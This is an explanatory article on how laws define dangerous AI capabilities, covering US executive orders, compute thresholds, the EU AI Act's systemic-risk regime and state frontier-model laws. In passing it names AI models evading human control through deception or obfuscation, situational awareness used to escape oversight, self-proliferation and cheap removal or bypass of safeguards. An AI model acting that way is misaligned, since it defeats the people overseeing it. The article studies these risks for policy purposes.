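# Dangerous AI capabilities in law: dual-use foundation models, systemic risk and compute thresholds

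## What a dangerous capability is and how the idea entered law in 2023

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the model escaped human control. The standard example is helping someone make a biological weapon. Rules about AI have mostly dealt with where people use it, such as in policing or critical infrastructure. Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have added rules that apply to certain models because of what they can do, regardless of who uses them.

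In the United States, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, creating a category of "dual-use foundation models". Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 again treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union's AI Act, on which negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023, puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Both the 2023 order and the Act treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a first sign that it may be dangerous.

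### Capability, propensity and risk

Suppose a model can give a user correct, step-by-step help with producing a dangerous pathogen. This capability is separate from whether the model will give that help when asked and from the chance that anyone comes to harm.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished a model's capabilities from its propensity to use them. They proposed that developers run dangerous capability evaluations, to find out whether a model has a dangerous skill, and alignment evaluations, to find out whether it tends to use its skills harmfully. Refusal is a matter of propensity, so a model that is able to help with dangerous work on pathogens still has that capability even if it refuses every request about them. The distinction matters because further training costing a few hundred dollars can often remove the safeguards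 that companies train into their models, as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Most of what determines risk lies outside the model. The risk of a deliberate outbreak, for example, depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they can get access to the model, obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and how quickly health authorities would notice. The same pathogen model poses much less risk on a locked server with a few vetted users than as a free download. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-funded terrorist groups intent on mass harm often fail.

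They nonetheless proposed a shortcut that leaves most of this out. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it acts on aims its makers did not intend. "Extreme" here means damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The shortcut is deliberately pessimistic. Koessler and colleagues object to a similar habit among AI companies because a limit that ignores likelihood can be too strict, since attackers may never get access and society may strengthen its defences. But they grant that capability is much easier to assess than risk, which is the main argument for the shortcut. Risk also depends on conditions in the outside world, which a developer cannot test in-house.

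### Where "dual-use" comes from

The term "dual-use" is older than AI policy. In export control, it covers goods, software and technology that have ordinary civilian uses but would also help a buyer make weapons. Governments keep lists of these items, and exporters need a licence to ship them. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, through which some forty states coordinate their lists, has "dual-use goods and technologies" in its full name. Life scientists extended the term from goods to knowledge. In 2004 a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink described a "dual use dilemma" in biotechnology, where an experiment that helps researchers understand a disease may also help someone spread it. The US government adopted an oversight policy for "dual use research of concern" in 2012.

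AI models raise the same difficulty. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The system produced over 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons.

A general-purpose model still fits less easily on an export list than a centrifuge does. The list describes the centrifuge by its physical features, so a customs officer can check a machine against the description. No such description exists for a model that can help with a pathogen, because the model does many jobs and the centrifuge does one. The model's makers may not have intended or noticed that ability, and Anderljung and colleagues argue that nobody can test for every task such a model might perform. It can also gain abilities after release, when users train it further on specialised data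 or connect it to new tools. A buyer who wants a hundred centrifuges has to obtain each one, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

### The two papers of 2023, and training compute

In a May 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition (which includes instructions for a bioweapon), long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Most are skills for attacking or influencing people. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model and of whether it is being tested. It is on the list because it would help a misaligned system evade oversight.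 The list leaves out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, although an attacker would want those too.

In July, Anderljung and colleagues turned this list for testers into a proposed definition for regulators. Their paper cites the earlier one, and seven people co-wrote both. They defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" because many of the duties they proposed begin before anyone has tested the model. They admitted that this is the definition's weak point, because a regulator would have to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the law applied to it. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by novelty, as development that pushes beyond existing systems, and to leave danger out of the definition.

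In 2023 there was no rigorous method for predicting, before training, whether a planned model would be able to help with a pathogen. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers scale up training, but particular skills have sometimes appeared abruptly. Critics called these jumps a "mirage" produced by scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Anderljung and colleagues replied that getting the answer right is often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother score would predict when a model will do so.

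Hence the stand-in. One simple approach, they suggested, would be to cover any foundation model whose training uses more than some amount of computation, "for example" 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its weights, again and again, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. It is a quantity and not a speed, though the abbreviations invite confusion (FLOP/s is the speed). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week that makes

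$$312 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 604{,}800\ \text{s} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

To reach 10<sup>26</sup>, a developer would need to run roughly 10,000 of these chips at full speed for a year. In practice it would need more chips or more time, because chips run well below full speed. For comparison, Scharre cited leaked information that OpenAI's GPT-4 took around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

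Unlike a model's capabilities, its training compute is known early. Developers plan it carefully because it accounts for most of the cost. Anderljung and colleagues put the compute cost of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run at about $100 million or more. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a measure but call it an imperfect proxy for risk. They would count only the main training run, while the AI Act's preamble also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

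### From voluntary commitments to law

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied to models more powerful overall than any released at the time. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The companies agreed to test whether their models could help with weapons, and to test for cyber capabilities, the effects of tool use, self-replication and societal harms such as bias. They also agreed to share information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities". The two papers use the same vocabulary, and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had helped to write both. The papers therefore probably influenced the commitments,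 although the commitments cite no sources.

Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October. Until official testing guidance existed, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools, and self-replication. The same White House had listed these subjects in the same sequence in July, so the executive order almost certainly reused that list.

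The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model seems to borrow from the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order refers to "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" (Federal Register, 2023). Both texts also describe non-experts designing and synthesising weapons, and both use the figure 10<sup>26</sup>. Executive orders carry no footnotes, so the borrowing remains an inference, though a strong one. The only acknowledged outside help with the drafting came from RAND, a research organisation. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a critic of the order, accused RAND of playing an outsized role. RAND's spokesperson had described its part as initial recommendations for some provisions.

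The order went further than the paper by covering narrow models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which it set a much lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Anderljung and colleagues had left such models to other laws.

On the same day as the order, the Group of Seven (G7) released a voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Inflection, one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those commitments. The similar wording of the two texts supports this, and both include the caveat that cyber capabilities can have useful defensive applications.

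Two days later, on 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) attributed the danger to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The phrase came from a British government definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted in its report on the summit. The declaration singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also covered some narrow AI, but it imposed no duties and set no threshold.

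EU negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act on 9 December, and the final text acknowledges that it drew on earlier work. *Recital 110*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act on the European Commission's site, attributes its list of risks to unnamed "international approaches". It repeats Bletchley's phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and most of the G7's list. A missing comma shows that some of the wording passed from the White House to the EU through the G7. The White House had written "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 code dropped the comma after "design", and the EU recital has the same error.

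There is less evidence of influence on the Act's legal test. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, which is close to the Bletchley formula. Its compute figure of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP came about six weeks after the US order set 10<sup>26</sup>. The recital credits international approaches for the list of risks, but not for the definition or the compute figure. Influence on both is likely, but it is not recorded.

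### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In this field, a threshold is a value set in advance above which a developer must take additional measures. Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds by what they measure.

A compute threshold is a set number of training operations. A developer can estimate a model's total before training starts and knows it once training ends, but the total doesn't show whether the model can, for example, help someone work with a pathogen. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use the threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve testing, oversight and some precautions such as better security, and not to decide whether a company may release a model.

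They would rely mainly on capability thresholds for that decision. Such a threshold might require extra safeguards once a model can guide a non-expert through making a pathogen. Whether a model has crossed a threshold can be tested only during or after training, although developers can look for early warnings in smaller models. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies based on capability thresholds, but regulators had not yet used such thresholds. Executive Order 14409 has since brought the idea into US policy. Under the order, the government uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

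A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm. Other industries have them. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. An AI equivalent might cap how far a model's release may raise the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Expected harm is in principle the right thing to measure, but estimating it means accounting for users, safeguards and defences as well as the model, and Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates still highly unreliable. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to underestimate the risk.

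They recommend working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. A regulator or company first sets that level, then maps the steps by which a model's help could lead to an outbreak, and uses the map to work out how capable a model can be before the risk exceeds the limit. That level of capability becomes the capability threshold, which developers test against. The risk estimate informs the threshold but doesn't automatically determine it.

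Neither of the 2023 regimes contains a risk threshold in this sense, although the AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The US order also defined its category by dangerous capabilities, but the compute figure was to trigger the duty to report until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions.

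## The US category of dual-use foundation models, its repeal and what followed

The capability test in section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110 and the interim compute test in section 4.2 could classify the same model differently. Later American rules have mostly used one or the other.

### The definition in section 3(k)

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives the definition in full. A model had to meet five conditions:

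- Its developer trained it on broad data, which leaves out a system that has seen only chest X-rays.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, such as the next word in a sentence, and not from labels that people supply.
- It has "at least tens of billions of parameters", which is another name for weights.
- It works across a wide range of contexts.
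- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Only the last condition concerns danger. The others describe a large language model as of 2023, and the parameter count narrows the definition the most. A model with 8 billion parameters falls outside it even if the model is very good at planning cyberattacks, and it is unclear whether a model with 15 billion is covered.

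The order gave three examples of dangerous performance, introduced by "such as", so other kinds could also count. The first was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that only saves a trained virologist some time doesn't fit this example, though it might still pose a serious risk under the general wording. The second was enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets. The third was evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

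A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against use of the dangerous abilities. This rule and the words "easily modified" focused the definition on what someone could get the model to do with a little effort. That makes sense because users who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply. But the order did not define "easily", "substantially" or "high levels of performance", and it set up no procedure for deciding whether a particular model qualified.

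### The duty to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to. The companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

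Until Commerce defined which models and clusters this covered, the duty applied above the order's interim lines of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as strings of DNA. A cluster counted if its machines sat in a single data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in

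$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}.$$

The 10<sup>23</sup> threshold fits poorly with the definition in section 3(k). Developers had to report a model trained only on protein sequences if it passed the threshold, but on a plain reading such a model isn't a dual-use foundation model, because it isn't trained on broad data and doesn't work across a wide range of contexts.

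The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the national defence. The Act lets the government demand information for studies of the industrial base. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, explained the reasoning in a proposed rule published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software were adopting AI, so BIS argued that the government needed to know who was building the most capable models, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. The safety reports were therefore legally part of an industrial survey. Section 4.2 let Commerce collect information about a model but not block its release.

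BIS had already sent a mandatory survey to companies in January 2024. The proposed rule would have required companies to notify BIS each quarter of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. Fine-tuning counted as training. BIS moved biological models to a separate survey, raised the networking speed in the cluster test to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey.

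The department never finalised the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024. The executive order behind the rule was revoked two months later.

### One model under both tests

Suppose a company trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which such models process text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token, two for making a prediction and four for working out how to adjust the weights. That gives

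$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The company then trains the model a little further on virology papers and laboratory protocols. Its testers find that the model can now guide a student with no laboratory experience through making a dangerous pathogen.

This model qualifies as a dual-use foundation model under section 3(k) because it meets the first four conditions and its help with the pathogen matches the order's first example almost word for word. Training it to refuse such requests would not change that classification. However, the company had no duty to report the model, because training it took only about a sixteenth of the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total is well above the lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>, but that applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, and this one was trained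 mostly on ordinary text.

If the company instead spent 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a larger model and left virology and hacking out of the training data, the model might have no dangerous abilities, but the company would still have to report it.

Missing the pathogen model is a worse mistake than requiring an unnecessary report. The report would take some of a company's staff time, but the omission would leave the government unaware of exactly the kind of model the order described. Commerce could have narrowed this gap by setting different technical conditions, but its proposed rule kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

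### Revocation and what survived it

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The new order cancelled 78 orders and memoranda, on subjects from border policy to drug prices, and attributed "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" to the previous administration. It contained no reason specific to AI. Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025) provided one, describing existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". Trump had also claimed during his campaign that Biden's order hindered innovation.

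The reporting duty was a small barrier. If 15 companies had shared the 5,000 hours equally, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, while a single training run at the threshold cost around $100 million. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) similarly identifies two main kinds of regulation in the Biden order, on AI companies and on cloud companies, and describes both as small compared with what the Trump administration later built. The mismatch between the Biden order's two tests was a better reason to change it, but neither of Trump's orders mentioned the mismatch.

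The revocation didn't automatically cancel everything agencies had done under the order. Executive Order 14179 required officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could base a similar survey on it. The national emergency over malicious cyber activity also remained in force, as Trump informed the House of Representatives in March 2025. Biden had relied on that emergency when he directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

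### The export control on model weights

Five days before the revocation, Commerce had added the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold to export controls. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025, dealt mostly with chips but also added model weights to the control list, under entry 4E091 according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The entry covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Closed-weight models are those whose developers keep the weights private. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the compute threshold was the same as in Biden's order. Exceeding it had a heavier consequence under the framework, because a company would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad.

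Companies were to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) later contrasted this argument with the department's treatment of Anthropic.

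The control on model weights seems to have stayed in the regulations without effect. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS hadn't specifically addressed the controls on weights. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). At the end of June, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement.

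### Executive Order 14409 and the covered frontier model

Trump signed a new order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. He had postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

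*Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It contains no compute threshold or parameter count. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary for developers, who can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners.

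The main weakness of the old reporting test was that a dangerous model could escape it merely by being trained with little compute. Measuring what a model can do avoids this problem. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes such a benchmark as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. But the benchmark covers only one of the three dangers in section 3(k). The hypothetical pathogen model would escape again, this time because its dangerous skill is in biology.

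It's also hard for outsiders to judge, because both the tests and the threshold are secret. With a published compute threshold, a company can count its own training operations and compare them with the number. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that holding sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

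### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after the order and before the benchmarking process was due, the Commerce Department separately restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applied to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

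Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass its models' safeguards, though Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, a senior official blamed the company's response to the problem. In both accounts, the restriction followed from a bypass of safeguards, whereas the 2023 definition in section 3(k) covered a dangerous model whether or not its safeguards worked.

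Commerce relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found this new in several ways. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not one. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreigners. The firm accepted that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for its concern.

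An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, writing that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In July the head of BIS told a House committee that the action had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

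### Voluntary review or licensing

Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Critics say the government got much the same result by other means. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did, because any developer that turned down a request could remember what had happened to Anthropic. The criticism also comes from the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing".

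Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August but gave no details of it, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covered. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, worries that an administration could abuse the framework by giving its political allies early access, or by holding back one company's model while letting a rival's through, and that nobody outside would see the rules. Conner still acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

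The order itself doesn't create a licensing requirement. Just Security published an argument that it couldn't, because it cites no statute that would support one. But for 18 days in June, Anthropic did need a licence under export law before any foreigner could use two of its models. Whether a standing licensing system now exists depends on whether developers can refuse a review without consequences. The case of GPT-5.6 suggests that at least one large company did not want to risk refusing. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened that summer, but whether it also describes the rules will be unclear until the government publishes the framework.

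### State definitions

The states kept using compute thresholds while the federal government moved towards secret capability tests. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including fine-tuning, whether or not it has dangerous capabilities. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a "large frontier developer" is a developer of such a model that also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

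Dangerous abilities come in afterwards, through the definition of "catastrophic risk". The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster to which the developer's model contributes. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. These are recognisably the dangers listed in section 3(k), with numerical thresholds for harm added. The definition excludes risks from information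 that is already public in much the same form.

Legislators narrowed the bill by amendment. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, the amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The law therefore doesn't cover the pathogen model, which took 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, or some leading models of 2026 that took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can recommend new definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but only the legislature can adopt them.

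New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. A compute threshold alone misses such models because distillation can transfer much of the larger model's ability with far less computation. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, partly by adopting its $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers that also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

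## How the EU classifies models with systemic risk

American rules have mostly used either a compute threshold or a capability test, while the EU's AI Act uses both. Under the Act, a model's legal category depends on its capabilities, and a compute threshold determines who bears the burden of proof.

### The definitions in Article 3

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many products. A company can't easily check its model against that wording, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.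 A model that meets these criteria but can only transcribe speech still doesn't count as general-purpose. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

High-impact capabilities, under Article 3(64), are those that match or exceed the most advanced models'. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) has three parts:

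- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

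In finance, where the term is older, a systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, as when one bank's failure brings down others (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). The AI Act instead ties the risk to the abilities of a single model.

### Two routes and a presumption

A general-purpose model can qualify as having systemic risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

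The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the model's parameters, training data and compute, its kinds of input and output, its benchmark results, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could therefore designate a model partly because it is popular, which was not possible under the American definition of 2023.

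The guidelines left the "technical tools" for the first route to later delegated acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers the main law gives it. In their absence, Article 51(2) provides a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The hypothetical pathogen model, at 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, falls below that threshold. Its maker would have no duty to notify anyone, because without a delegated act only a compute figure triggers that duty. The model could still belong in the category, either by designation or because its capabilities match those of the best models. In the second case, the law would already apply to the company, but the company would have no official test for determining that.

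### Where the figure came from

Little is public about how negotiators settled on the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traced the deal partly to an unpublished Commission proposal and found the figure in a leaked compromise text that Spain, then holding the EU Council presidency, had circulated on 7 December 2023. The European Commission later explained in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros. These are reasons to have a threshold, but they would support one twice as high nearly as well.

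My best guess at the reasoning would be GPT-4, if the leaked estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> was in the drafters' minds.

On 9 December 2023, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) objected that the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk was too high. He counted only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted instead that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had planned for. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) wrote that few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including France's Mistral. His prediction looks right so far. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold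 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Notice and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies often know this in advance because they allocate computing power before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total at that point. A company that decides on 1 March to train a model using 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations has until 15 March to give notice, even though training may take months. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep tracking its total, including any training after release.

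The company can argue in its notice that the model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if the model isn't finished. The Commission also advises adding details such as the model's size, data and training methods. The arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, which becomes harder the further the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

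The company's duties continue after it files its arguments and end only if the Commission accepts those arguments. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

### The duties and the four specified risks

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties still apply if the provider releases the weights openly. The European Commission notes that the provider may need to address the risks before an open release, because safeguards are easier to remove afterwards.

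The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The first three risks on the list closely match the dangers in Biden's order. Hacker and colleagues describe the list as a compromise between people worried about extreme harms and people worried about more immediate ones, such as discrimination. They object that it leaves out fundamental rights almost entirely. A company that signs the code must still consider those rights when it looks for other risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt this will have much effect in practice.

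### A moving frontier and a fixed threshold

The definition of high-impact capabilities does not specify a level of danger. Even if every model were harmless, the most advanced would still have high-impact capabilities. Suppose that this year's best models can guide a student through making a pathogen, and that next year's are far better at everything. This year's models could then drop out of the definition, although they would be just as useful to the student. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".

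They also show how the words "specific to" in the definition of systemic risk make the problem worse. Under the reading they think prevails, a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than older models do, which excludes even a serious risk that is about the same in both. Their examples of harm from ordinary models include fake nudes of real people made with image generators.

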